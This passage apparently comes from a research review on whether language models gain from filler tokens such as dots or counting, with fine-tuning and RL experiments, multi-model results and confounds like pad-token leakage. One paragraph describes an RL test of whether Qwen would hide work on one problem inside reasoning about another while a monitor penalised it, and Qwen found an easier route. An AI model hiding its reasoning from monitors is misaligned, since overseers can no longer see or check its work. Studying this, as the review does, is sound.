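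After fine-tuning, the models could handle the copies but almost never beat their original scores. One of the larger ones, a DeepSeek model, improved slightly. Other fillers, such as rare symbols, Greek letters or the words "think" and "wait", did worse than copies. Training the models to predict the filler as well also did worse than copies.

The writer was puzzled and offered three possible reasons. The first was the training method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shared short dimension is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many, which may be too few to learn a new procedure. The second was that training may have been too short, although progress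 seemed to be levelling off. A commenter replied that progress always seems to level off when the size of the updates shrinks on a schedule, as it usually does, so the curve was weak evidence that longer training would not help. The third was that there may be nothing to gain without more serial computation.

Bits per character could also easily hide a real gain. In the middle of a page, the model already has hundreds of earlier positions to work with, and most words need no calculation. If the copies doubled the probability of one token in a hundred, and tokens averaged four characters, the score would improve by 1 bit in 400 characters, or 0.0025 bits per character. A question with a short prompt and a hard answer would have been a better test.

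### Imitating Claude, and rewarding right answers

Baherwani and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-235B gain more from filler, which helps it only in a narrow range of settings. They first fine-tuned it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5, which gains reliably, using filler and answers that Claude had produced for synthetic arithmetic problems. They varied the filler (a count to 100 or ellipses) and whether the training covered the whole output or only the answer. They also tried training on only the problems that Claude had got right with filler.

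Qwen learned to reproduce the filler, and its arithmetic improved, but in every version it improved just as much without filler. The researchers think this was to be expected. Whatever Claude computes while it counts to 100 stays in its internal vectors, so the text Qwen copied contained no trace of the method.

Their choice of task made success less likely. Before training, Qwen got only 11% of such arithmetic problems right when it answered immediately, and no kind of filler made a difference. All 17 kinds had, however, helped it count the variables in a piece of code.

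The next experiment used reinforcement learning, this time updating all of Qwen's weights. The model could write filler of its choice before answering four-digit multiplication problems. It attempted each problem 32 times, and the reward depended only on whether the product was correct. After 114 updates, its accuracy when answering immediately, without solved examples, had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%.

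Within about 30 updates, Qwen had also dropped most kinds of filler and settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie"). In a similar run on arithmetic, it kept switching between kinds of filler and produced new ones, such as lists of cities and shapes.

There is little evidence that the model learned which filler works best. The researchers rewarded only the answer, not the filler, so training never directly encouraged the choice of a particular filler. That choice could drift as a side effect of other changes to the weights. After training, the NATO alphabet lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while counting, which the model hadn't settled on, raised it by 2.0. Even these differences may be noise. With the 1,000 problems that the researchers normally used, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points if one treats the two scores as separate samples.

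In a larger test of 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.19% with immediate answers, 73.62% after prefilled random numbers and 73.30% when it wrote the random numbers itself. The larger gain, 0.43 points, is 0.7 standard errors, so a true gain of more than about 1.7 points is unlikely. In five comparisons on the untrained model, with ten solved examples in the prompt, random numbers had added between 0.8 and 3.6 points. Training may have reduced the gain from filler while raising the baseline, which would be expected if Qwen got better at multiplying within the token positions it has without filler.

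On another measure, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is right, the model scored 1.07 points higher with self-generated filler than without. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers at once, which would make its attempts more varied without making any single one more reliable. They have no direct evidence for this, and anything else that made the attempts more varied would produce the same pattern.

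Finally, the researchers tested whether Qwen would learn to hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another. The model got two GSM8K problems in one prompt, and its reward depended on the answer to the second. In one version, another model read the reasoning on the first problem and lowered the reward if it contained anything relevant to the second. Qwen got 96.5% of the second problems right, and 94.4% when the researchers deleted its reasoning on the first. Replacing that reasoning with a single random token fully restored accuracy, so the model needed something in that position but wasn't using the reasoning tokens to work on the second problem. Another version penalised long reasoning on the second problem relative to the first, and Qwen responded by writing more about the first. In both versions, Qwen learned an easier way to earn the reward than hidden computation.

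### Too little training, or the wrong kind?

LoRA is the least convincing explanation for these failures. Goyal and colleagues updated every weight when they fine-tuned with pauses. On SQuAD they ran 10,000 updates of 256 examples each, but the score rose by 3.8 points when runs varied by about 3. The reinforcement learning on Qwen and the 3SUM training on dots alone also changed all the weights. Kim and colleagues mention smaller gains in their first LoRA runs, but one of the two 8-billion-parameter models they trained with LoRA gained 4.4 points on mathematics, a larger gain than three of the four models they trained in full.

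The amount of training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pretraining with pauses exposed the model to about 20 billion of them, while Qwen made about 117,000 attempts at multiplication, with feedback only on whether each product was right. But the amount of training can't be the full explanation, because Pfau and colleagues' model was trained on 10 million 3SUM problems with dots and learned nothing from the dots.

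The two results may differ because some tasks reward partial progress and others don't. When a model searches a passage for an answer, one more position that attends to the right sentence can help a little, and training can build on that. A partial solution doesn't help at all in parity and helps very little in 3SUM, so the model needs training examples that show the steps.

Unsuitable tasks explain some of the failures. Predicting ordinary text leaves little room for a gain, and arithmetic was too hard for Qwen. But reinforcement learning didn't produce a gain in Qwen on multiplication either, and that task does allow one, since Opus 4.5 gains about 10 points from filler on the same problems.

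None of these attempts trained a large released model on demonstrations of a parallel method, which is what worked on 3SUM. For four-digit multiplication, the demonstrations could write out the 16 independent products of single digits, and later examples could replace them with dots. Claude's counting contained no such demonstration. Until someone runs that experiment, the failures to train large models to benefit from filler are weak evidence that they can't. Brauer and colleagues found gains in open-weight models that hadn't been trained on such demonstrations, so ordinary training must sometimes be enough.

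## Tests of newer models without filler training

Most of the evidence that ordinary training can be enough for a model to benefit from filler tokens comes from two papers from July 2026. Baherwani and colleagues tested thirteen models with the same filler on two kinds of calculation. Brauer and colleagues tested fewer models, but on questions that also require facts, spelling and algebra.

### Thirteen models and a count to 100

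In the multiplication task, a model multiplies two four-digit numbers. The arithmetic problems nest five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, including integer division and remainders. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, which equals 6, where % gives the remainder after division. Each model got 1,000 problems of each kind, with ten solved examples in the prompt. It answered each problem twice, once immediately and once after a count from 1 to 100.

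The table gives accuracy in percent, listing accuracy for immediate answers first. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. The first six models are closed, and the other seven have public weights. An asterisk marks models whose APIs do not let researchers prefill the answer label.

| Model | Arithmetic | Gain | Multiplication | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | +11.2 | 71.8 → 81.8 | +10.0 |
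| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 → 72.8 | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | +8.7 | 61.0 → 65.8 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | +10.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 → 30.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | +0.1 | 98.5 → 100.0 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | −1.8 | 70.6 → 77.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | +0.6 | 77.0 → 82.7 | +5.7 |
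| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | +0.2 | 31.5 → 35.8 | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | −0.6 | 92.0 → 95.1 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | −2.9 | 99.3 → 99.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | −1.3 | 69.6 → 69.2 | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | +1.5 | 42.2 → 39.2 | −3.0 |

Counting clearly helped Opus 4.5 on both tasks, and it helped Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 by about 9 to 11 points on arithmetic. No open-weight model gained on arithmetic, but four of the seven gained 3 to 7 points on multiplication. Of these gains, GLM-4.7's is the smallest relative to its error, at about two standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples. With 26 comparisons in the table, one result of that size could easily be luck.

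Some of these null results are more informative than others. Qwen3.5-397B already got 99.3% of the multiplications right, so filler could hardly improve its score. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, got only 42% right and still did slightly worse after counting, which makes a true gain of more than about 1.5 points unlikely. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, where it had about as much room to improve as Sonnet 4.5.

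For Opus 4.5, the benefit does not depend on counting. Almost all of the 17 kinds of filler raised its scores and none lowered them, although random tokens helped only on arithmetic. Opus 4.5 did at least as well when it wrote the filler itself. On multiplication, it gained 10.2 points after writing the word "pause" repeatedly, compared with 8.9 points when the researchers inserted the same words.

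### Opus 4.6 and its 30 points

The largest number in the table, for Opus 4.6 on the arithmetic problems, is the least reliable because the model often reasoned in words. This left about 410 usable answers without filler and about 80 with it.

Those numbers are compatible with no gain from filler. The model got roughly 250 of its 410 usable answers right without filler, and about 73 of 80 right with it. Those 73 could all be problems that it can answer immediately, if it tended to reason aloud on the harder ones. Baherwani and colleagues also report that Opus 4.6 reasoned in 90% of outputs in one configuration and scored 90.7% on the remaining outputs, while in another it reasoned in 68% and scored 80.8% on the rest.

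Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6 gives another reason for doubt. It compares the two Opus models on mathematics without chain-of-thought, measuring how long a person takes to solve problems that the model has an even chance of solving. For both models, this time was about 2.4 minutes when the problem was stated once and about 3.3 minutes when it was repeated five times. Since the two models are about equally good at immediate answers and gain about equally from repetition, it would be odd if counting helped Opus 4.6 almost three times as much as Opus 4.5.

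Opus 4.6's 7-point gain on multiplication is much more credible. Its standard errors imply about 1,000 usable answers in each condition, so the researchers must have discarded very few. GPT-5.2's small gain on arithmetic has the same weakness as Opus 4.6's large one, because the standard error implies that only about half of GPT-5.2's answers after counting were usable.

### A second instruction

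Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model do two things at once. The system message told Opus 4.5 to multiply as before, but to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Opus 4.5 wrote "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other products did not fall. About a quarter of random products are odd, so each percentage is based on about 250 problems, and the 11-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors.

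In two harder versions, the model had to write "N/A" when the product left a remainder of 2 after division by 3, or when four times the product left a remainder of 5 after division by 7. With filler, Opus 4.5 did so on 10% of the relevant problems in the first version and 1% in the second, barely more than without filler.

The researchers describe the model as checking a property of an answer it has not yet produced. This takes little computation for odd products, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit. Qwen3-235B's results suggest that filler can also change which instruction a model follows. It never wrote "N/A" without filler but did so on 98.8% of odd products after writing out a count, which looks more like a change in behaviour than a gradual improvement in calculation. Its accuracy on the remaining products fell from 69% to 52%.

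### Facts, letters and equations

Brauer and colleagues chose questions with an identifiable intermediate result, such as the age at which Mozart died. They used the five-example prompts described earlier and tried dots, counting and the alphabet as filler, each at several lengths. The table gives an example question and answer for each task, and accuracy in percent without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
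|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? (128) | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon? (80) | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of an unstated name | What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana? (h) | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (164) | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

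The real equation prompts define five variables, most of which are irrelevant to the question, so the model also has to find the relevant ones. Kimi K2 was given the easier version of the equations mentioned earlier.

The scores with filler mostly come from filler lengths that worked well, which exaggerates the gains a little, but this can't explain the result on the equations. DeepSeek V3 answered 800 of them, and its 30-point gain is more than 12 standard errors. Every filler length the researchers tried on this task produced a significant gain in both models.

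Filler tokens hardly helped Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 47% on the letter questions and did not rise on addition. With 637 letter questions, a 4-point difference could be due to chance unless the model's answers with and without filler were unusually consistent.

Kimi K2.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought, gained about as much from filler as Kimi K2. With prefilled filler, its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations, with 1,000 questions per task. When the model wrote its own filler on the equations, counting to 25 raised accuracy from 28.7% to 45.8%, a larger gain than from the 25 dots described earlier. The filler therefore does not have to be prefilled to help, though the model still needed solved examples to show it the format.

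These papers present their results as following Greenblatt's tests of closed models. According to Brauer and colleagues, Greenblatt found gains in Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 and in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. The largest gain they cite is for Gemini 3 Pro on questions that require three facts in a chain, where a count to 300 raised accuracy from 18% to 34%. Outsiders can run the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on their own machines, which rules out a hidden reasoning step. Tests on sums of two facts were run this way and still showed a gain.

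### Small models and unfinished ones

The models in both papers are very large. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, although each uses fewer than 40 billion per token. In 2025, Jang and colleagues tested much smaller models, without solved examples, on MMLU and on the harder science questions in ARC. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with 64 spaces as filler.

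| Model | Parameters | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 40.6 → 43.9 | 42.7 → 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 60.0 → 57.0 | 74.9 → 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.0 → 67.0 | 78.6 → 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 78.7 → 78.2 | 92.2 → 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 82.5 → 82.7 | 95.2 → 95.1 |

With the best filler for each model, the largest gain was 12.4 points, for SmolLM2. Jang and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most because the extra positions make up for their lack of parameters. The table supports this only in part, since Gemma, the second smallest, lost 3 points on MMLU. The larger models also had little room to improve on ARC.

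SmolLM2's gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that only very large models can use filler. But a small model choosing among four letters can improve without doing more computation on the question. For example, if it is biased towards one letter, spaces before the answer might weaken that bias. Jang and colleagues did not run a control with the spaces before the question, which would have helped rule this out.

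They also tested OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, at many points during its training, which no other study of filler has done for a released language model. They used 64 line breaks as filler and measured scores on ARC. Throughout the first stage, which is more than 90% of pretraining, filler lowered the score. From the middle of the second stage, the score with filler caught up with the baseline and slightly passed it. During instruction tuning, filler added about 1 point at each of 14 checkpoints.

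This is the expected result if the model gradually learns to benefit from filler during training. However, one percentage point on ARC is only about 12 questions. The 14 checkpoints also provide less support than 14 independent tests would, because they are versions of nearly the same model and all answered the same questions. The early losses may show only that a model performs poorly on unusual prompts early in training, and that this problem fades as the model improves.

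### What goes with a gain

Models that are equally accurate when answering immediately can gain different amounts from filler. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.5 each scored about 70% on the same 1,000 multiplications when they answered immediately. After the filler count, Qwen's score did not change, DeepSeek's rose by 7 points and Opus's rose by 10.

Across all three studies, Qwen models from 14 billion to 480 billion parameters gained little, while Llama models of 8 billion and about 400 billion gained more. This suggests that how each developer trains its models matters more than their size. Ceiling effects explain some of Qwen's weak results, though, and Qwen3-235B did benefit from other kinds of filler and on another task.

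The task matters just as much within a single model. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on equations in one paper and nothing on nested arithmetic in the other. Both tasks chain a few operations on small numbers, but the nested problems have more operations and their intermediate results can grow large, so they may need more consecutive steps than Kimi can fit into its layers. The two experiments also used different prompts and filler lengths, and nobody has run both tasks under the same conditions.

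How parallel a task looks is a poor guide to how much filler tokens help. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations but only 3 on the sums of two facts, even though the sums look more parallel. In the equation example, the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164, with each step depending on the one before, whereas in the sum it can look up tungsten and carbon in parallel. The result is consistent with the limit on serial depth, because four short steps can fit into 61 layers. The extra positions may help with other parts of the work, such as picking out the right definition from five similar ones.

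### Floors and ceilings

On nested arithmetic, filler clearly helped only models that scored above 30% when answering immediately. Baherwani and colleagues think a model needs some minimum ability before filler helps. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it got 0.9% of the arithmetic problems right, and none of the 17 fillers made a difference.

A low baseline could produce this pattern even if filler helped all models equally, because the same improvement moves a low score by fewer points. The odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) give a rough way to allow for this. Counting took Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic:

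(0.570 / 0.430) / (0.458 / 0.542) ≈ 1.57

Opus's odds of answering correctly rose by a factor of 1.57 with filler. The same factor would take Qwen3-235B from 11.0% to 16.2% and Kimi K2.5 from 23.4% to 32.4%. With filler they scored 9.7% and 22.8%, far too low for sampling error to explain. An effect as strong as the one in Opus would therefore have been detectable despite the low baselines.

The calculation assumes that each model has some problems that are only slightly too hard for it. A model that solves the easiest tenth and finds the rest far too hard might not benefit from filler, however well it used it. This could be true of some of the weaker models on nested arithmetic. It fits Kimi K2 less well, since that model doubled its score on the equations from a baseline of 18%.

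### Length, short questions and examples

On the tasks in Brauer and colleagues, accuracy rises with the amount of filler, levels off and eventually falls. DeepSeek V3 scored best on single facts with 100 to 500 filler items, while 50 were enough for its small gain on sums. The thirteen-model comparison used the same filler length for every model, so the table may understate the gains of models that do best at another length. With ten solved examples, Qwen3-235B's multiplication score rose by an average of 0.8 points across the 17 fillers at 100 filler tokens, and by 2.1 points at another length.

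Short questions probably make gains easier to see. Baherwani and colleagues chose problems with few words so that 200 tokens of filler would greatly increase the number of positions. Opus 4.5 gained 10 to 11 points on these problems, against 6 on Greenblatt's longer competition problems. But competition problems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The equation prompts are not especially short, but the model can't finish the work on them until it reaches the end of the question, where it learns which variable to use. The multiplications also can't be finished before the end of the question.

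All the large gains in the two 2026 papers come from prompts with solved examples that contain filler. But more examples do not necessarily bring larger gains. For Qwen3-235B at 100 filler tokens, the average gain on multiplication was 1.6 points with two examples, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. Perhaps a couple of examples are enough to establish the format, and further ones improve the immediate answers in some of the same ways filler does. Chance may also play a part, since these gains are so small.

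### Compared with written reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues describe the filler gain as small next to what chain-of-thought adds on the same problems. Opus 4.5 gets 45.8% of the arithmetic problems right when it answers immediately, so chain-of-thought can add at most 54.2 points. Counting adds 11.2 points, about a fifth of that maximum. The filler gain is about a third of the maximum for Opus 4.5 on multiplication and 43% for DeepSeek V3 on the equations, the largest reliable gain in either paper.

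Chain-of-thought probably reaches close to 100% accuracy on the equations and the nested arithmetic, since each written step is a single operation that these models rarely get wrong. With filler, DeepSeek V3 still misses 39% of the equations and Opus 4.5 misses 43% of the arithmetic problems. Filler doesn't save tokens either, since counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens and a model could write out five to seven operations in fewer.

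Prefilled filler can still be cheaper to run because the software processes it in parallel instead of generating it token by token. Baherwani and colleagues expect this difference to grow because generation is limited by how fast AI chips read from memory, which is improving more slowly than their arithmetic speed.

### What changed after 2023?

One simple explanation is that newer models are better at answering immediately, so there are more problems they can solve with only a little extra help. GPT-4 got 10.5% of Greenblatt's generated arithmetic problems right, and Opus 4.5 got 45.8% of similar ones.

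The odds calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If counting had raised GPT-4's odds by the same factor of 1.57, its score would have risen from 10.5% to about 15.5%, but it was 10.3%. On the competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's odds by a factor of 1.26. The same factor would have raised GPT-4's score by 3.5 points, from 16.6% to 20.1%, which is slightly more than is plausible given Greenblatt's paired test. LaMDA had middling scores on several easier tests and gained nothing from dots on most of them. Newer models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B also had middling baselines and gained nothing from counting.

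Better immediate answers therefore seem to make a gain from filler tokens possible but do not guarantee one. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gained without reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought, so that training is not generally required.

The cause is hard to narrow down further because developers keep their training details private. A developer might have rewarded correct answers given without visible reasoning, or trained on short answers that follow some kind of padding. Short answers cost less, and Baherwani and colleagues point out another motive. Competitors often train their own models on a leading model's output, and reasoning that never appears in the output is hard to copy. Newer models' pretraining data may also include discussion of filler, because researchers have been posting prompts full of dots and number sequences online since at least 2023.

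The developers of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have released the models' weights but not the text and rewards used to train them, so outsiders can't check the training data for filler-like passages. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the training data for OLMo-2, along with its checkpoints. Researchers could search that data for such passages or retrain the model without them, although a gain of about 1 point would be difficult to trace to any particular source.

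## Accuracy changes that do not come from work on the question

Filler gives a model extra positions to work in, but it also changes the prompt in other ways. The model divides its attention among more tokens, the answer moves further from the question, and the filler is a kind of text the model has rarely seen. The model may also reply in a different format. Any of these changes can raise or lower accuracy even if the model computes nothing about the question at the filler positions.

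### Filler that cannot read the question

A model can work on the question at the filler positions only if those positions can attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B with four-digit multiplication by changing the attention mask so that the filler tokens could not attend to anything before the filler, including the question. The filler tokens could still attend to one another, and the answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler. The filler positions therefore received no information about the two numbers and could not compute any part of their product.

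The table gives the results for a count of about 100 tokens, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change in log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 57.3% | – |
| Counting | 60.9% | +0.630 |
| Counting, blocked from all earlier text | 60.7% | +0.641 |

Blocking the filler made almost no difference. The gain in accuracy is about 1.6 standard errors if one treats the scores as separate samples, but the log-probabilities show the same pattern, and their rise of 0.64 nearly doubles a typical probability. In another set of runs, the immediate answers scored only 41.8%, which the paper does not explain. Accuracy rose to 47.2% with ordinary counting and 48.8% with blocked counting. The 7-point gain with blocked counting is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

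Qwen's gain in this setting therefore does not come from multiplying at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that it may come from redistributed attention or changed positions, but they did not establish which. They mention another mask that stops the answer from attending to the filler, but do not report its scores. If the gain also survived that mask, changed positions would be the most likely cause.

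The results with ten solved examples suggest the same thing, but less strongly. Random numbers raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.0%, and to 67.5% when they could not attend to the question. When they could not attend to any earlier text, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for immediate answers in that run. Differences of this size are within two standard errors, so work on the question could still contribute a little.

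This result does not necessarily apply to every model. Qwen3-235B gains little from filler in most settings. The mask requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to Claude Opus 4.5. Brauer and colleagues did not report such a mask for DeepSeek V3, but when they swapped cached dots between questions, they found that DeepSeek's answers depend on what the dots contain.

### Slashes before the question

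Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a row of slashes between the system prompt and a mathematics problem. Because the slashes came before the problem, the models could not work on it while processing them. The models then wrote out their reasoning as usual. All six models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems.

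Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights add up to 1. If the slashes take some of the weight, less is left for the other tokens. In the first layer the slashes all have the same value vector, *v*, because nothing has yet been mixed into them. If the original tokens keep a share λ of the weight, the output of an attention head at a later token becomes:

new output = λ × old output + (1 − λ) × *v*

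This is an affine transformation: it scales a vector and adds another. Suppose the old output is (2, −1), *v* is (0.5, 0.5), and the slashes get a tenth of the attention weight. The new output is 0.9 × (2, −1) + 0.1 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1.85, −0.85). The output changes in a similar way at every later token, whatever the problem is about.

The shifted output then enters the first layer's feed-forward network, where an activation function reduces many of the numbers to nearly zero. Shi and colleagues found that adding slashes led to fewer near-zero activations and more large ones. They found that digits, operators and conjunctions normally have a higher proportion of near-zero activations than other tokens. They therefore suggest that the shift strengthens the model's representation of the tokens that matter most for mathematical reasoning.

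To test this, they removed the slashes and changed the activations directly. Their program finds activations close to zero in the first layer and moves them away from zero by random amounts, keeping their signs. The table compares the accuracy of the two methods, in percent.

| Model and test | Neither | Slashes | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
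| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Gains of similar size can have different causes, and these gains are small. One point on MATH-500 is five problems. When Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks, they tried various lengths and reported the best. They also tuned the activation changes separately for each model and benchmark. Picking the best of several settings inflates a score even when none of them works. If seven useless lengths each had a random error of 2 points, the best would appear to gain about 2.7 points on average.

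The mathematical argument that the shift spreads the activations out also has a gap. Shi and colleagues treat the added vector as random noise that averages zero, but they also point out, when explaining the shift, that identical slashes push in nearly the same direction every time.

Their results make it plausible that filler can change a score by a couple of points without helping the model work on the question. They do not explain the large gains in newer models. Filler placed before the question gave Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 little or no gain. DeepSeek's 30-point gain on equations is also about nine times as large as the largest gain from slashes on MATH-500.

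### Distance and unfamiliar text

Filler between a question and its answer also means that attention must reach further back to the question. In DeepSeek V3, the answer position gives up to 15.8% of its attention to the question when there is no filler. With filler, Brauer and colleagues measured 3% to 4% at the same layer. This need not hurt accuracy if the model gets the same information through the filler, but a model that stores nothing useful there would get less information from the question.

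Much longer filler can clearly lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted whitespace between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With 7,500 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell by 7.0 points from 87.8%, while a Gemini model's rose by 7.7 from 83.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers hid the added tokens from attention but kept the other tokens in the same positions. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy, even when nothing distracts the model.

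Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that reading of the hidden tokens. Hiding them leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, which the model never met in training, so the loss may come from the gap. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B questions from the MMLU exam with 4,096 tokens of added material:

| Added material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
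| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Neutral text of the same length reduced accuracy much less than whitespace did, so distance cannot explain most of the loss from whitespace. The more likely cause is that the model rarely reads thousands of blanks in a row. Whitespace caused no loss at 2,048 tokens, and most filler experiments use fewer than 300.

But the threshold differs between models. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.0% on MMLU with 1,024 spaces, 45.9% with 2,048 and 17.2% with 8,192, which is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-14B still scored 78.2% with 2,048 spaces and fell to 48.7% with 4,096. These prompts fit well within the context windows of this model family.

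The choice of token can affect accuracy at much shorter lengths. In the same experiments, more than 64 pad tokens severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama 3.1, which did better with pad tokens than with any other filler. Jang and colleagues point out that Llama has no special pad token, so the software used its end-of-text token instead, which had appeared many times in Llama's training. The other models' pad tokens are normally hidden from them, so these models had little chance to learn how to handle them.

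### Padding that leaks into the computation

Pad tokens can also get into an experiment by accident. Software adds them to the shorter prompts in a batch, and a mask should keep the model from attending to them. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) describes common programming mistakes that leave pad tokens visible to the model, such as not passing the mask to the Transformers library.

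One experiment deliberately reproduced the mistake in ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models by placing up to 128 visible pad tokens before the prompt. The models' internal vectors drifted from their usual values, most of all in the two Llama 2 models and the smallest Qwen models. With four or more pad tokens, the text written by Llama 2 and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen became drastically less similar to reference answers. Asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model gave a sensible reply with four pad tokens, an empty one with eight and gibberish with 16. The Gemma models were hardly affected and sometimes improved.

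In a filler experiment, this mistake could make filler appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a researcher runs immediate-answer prompts and prompts with 100 dots in the same batch. The software adds about 100 pad tokens to each of the shorter prompts. If the mask is missing, the immediate answers get worse, and the prompts with dots look better by comparison. Running each condition in its own batch reduces the problem, but checking that a prompt gets the same scores alone and in a batch is more reliable.

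### Replies in the wrong format

A model can also lose points because the filler changes what it writes. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B ten solved multiplications, after which it got 90.6% right with immediate answers. They then tried 17 kinds of filler, each about 100 tokens long, in both the examples and the test question. Some of the changes were enormous:

| Filler | Change in accuracy (points) |
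|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| US states | −89.7 |
| Animal names | −90.6 |

The model's multiplication scores fell after lists of words because it wrote long passages instead of short answers. Mixing animal names into Fibonacci numbers made the outputs so long that the server timed out, even when only a quarter of the filler was animal names. These scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the model could compute over animal names.

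Filler can also raise a model's score just by making more of its answers readable to the scoring program. Suppose the program cannot read 10% of a model's immediate answers, and 70% of the rest are right. The model scores 63%. If filler reduces the unreadable share to 2% and changes nothing else, the score rises by 5.6 points to 68.6%.

Solved examples in the prompt can change which fillers lower accuracy. In tests on the smaller Qwen3-235B, random numbers and digits of pi were among the fillers that lowered multiplication scores most without examples. With five or ten examples, the same fillers gave some of the best scores. The weights and the number of extra positions stayed the same, so the number of positions cannot explain the reversal. This may happen because digits between a multiplication problem and its answer look like part of the working until examples show otherwise.

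The evidence that fillers lower accuracy without examples is stronger than the evidence for how they rank with examples. At 100 tokens, the effects of the 17 fillers had a standard deviation of 5.2 points without examples and 1.2 points with ten. The researchers sampled each answer at random from the model's probabilities, so chance alone could produce much of the 1.2-point spread, and the ranking may mean little. But the examples clearly removed most of the drop in accuracy.

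The order of filler tokens can affect accuracy even when the tokens themselves stay the same. When Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 scrambled counting or alphabet sequences on questions that require adding a number to one fact, accuracy levelled off about 10% lower than with the ordered versions. Perhaps the model uses some of its computation to process a sequence it cannot predict, or perhaps it is more likely to treat scrambled letters as information relevant to the question.

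### The largest gain in a small model

SmolLM2 was already scoring above chance before its 12.4-point gain, the largest that Jang and colleagues report. Without filler, it scored over 40% on both MMLU and ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. Its 42.7% on ARC is what a model would get if it knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest. These scores address the worry that the model was only guessing beforehand, in which case its accuracy could only have risen.

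With 64 spaces, accuracy on ARC rose by 10.2 points. This is about five standard errors on 1,172 questions, which is too large to be chance. More than half of the gain appeared with only 16 spaces, and using more than 64 gave no further improvement.

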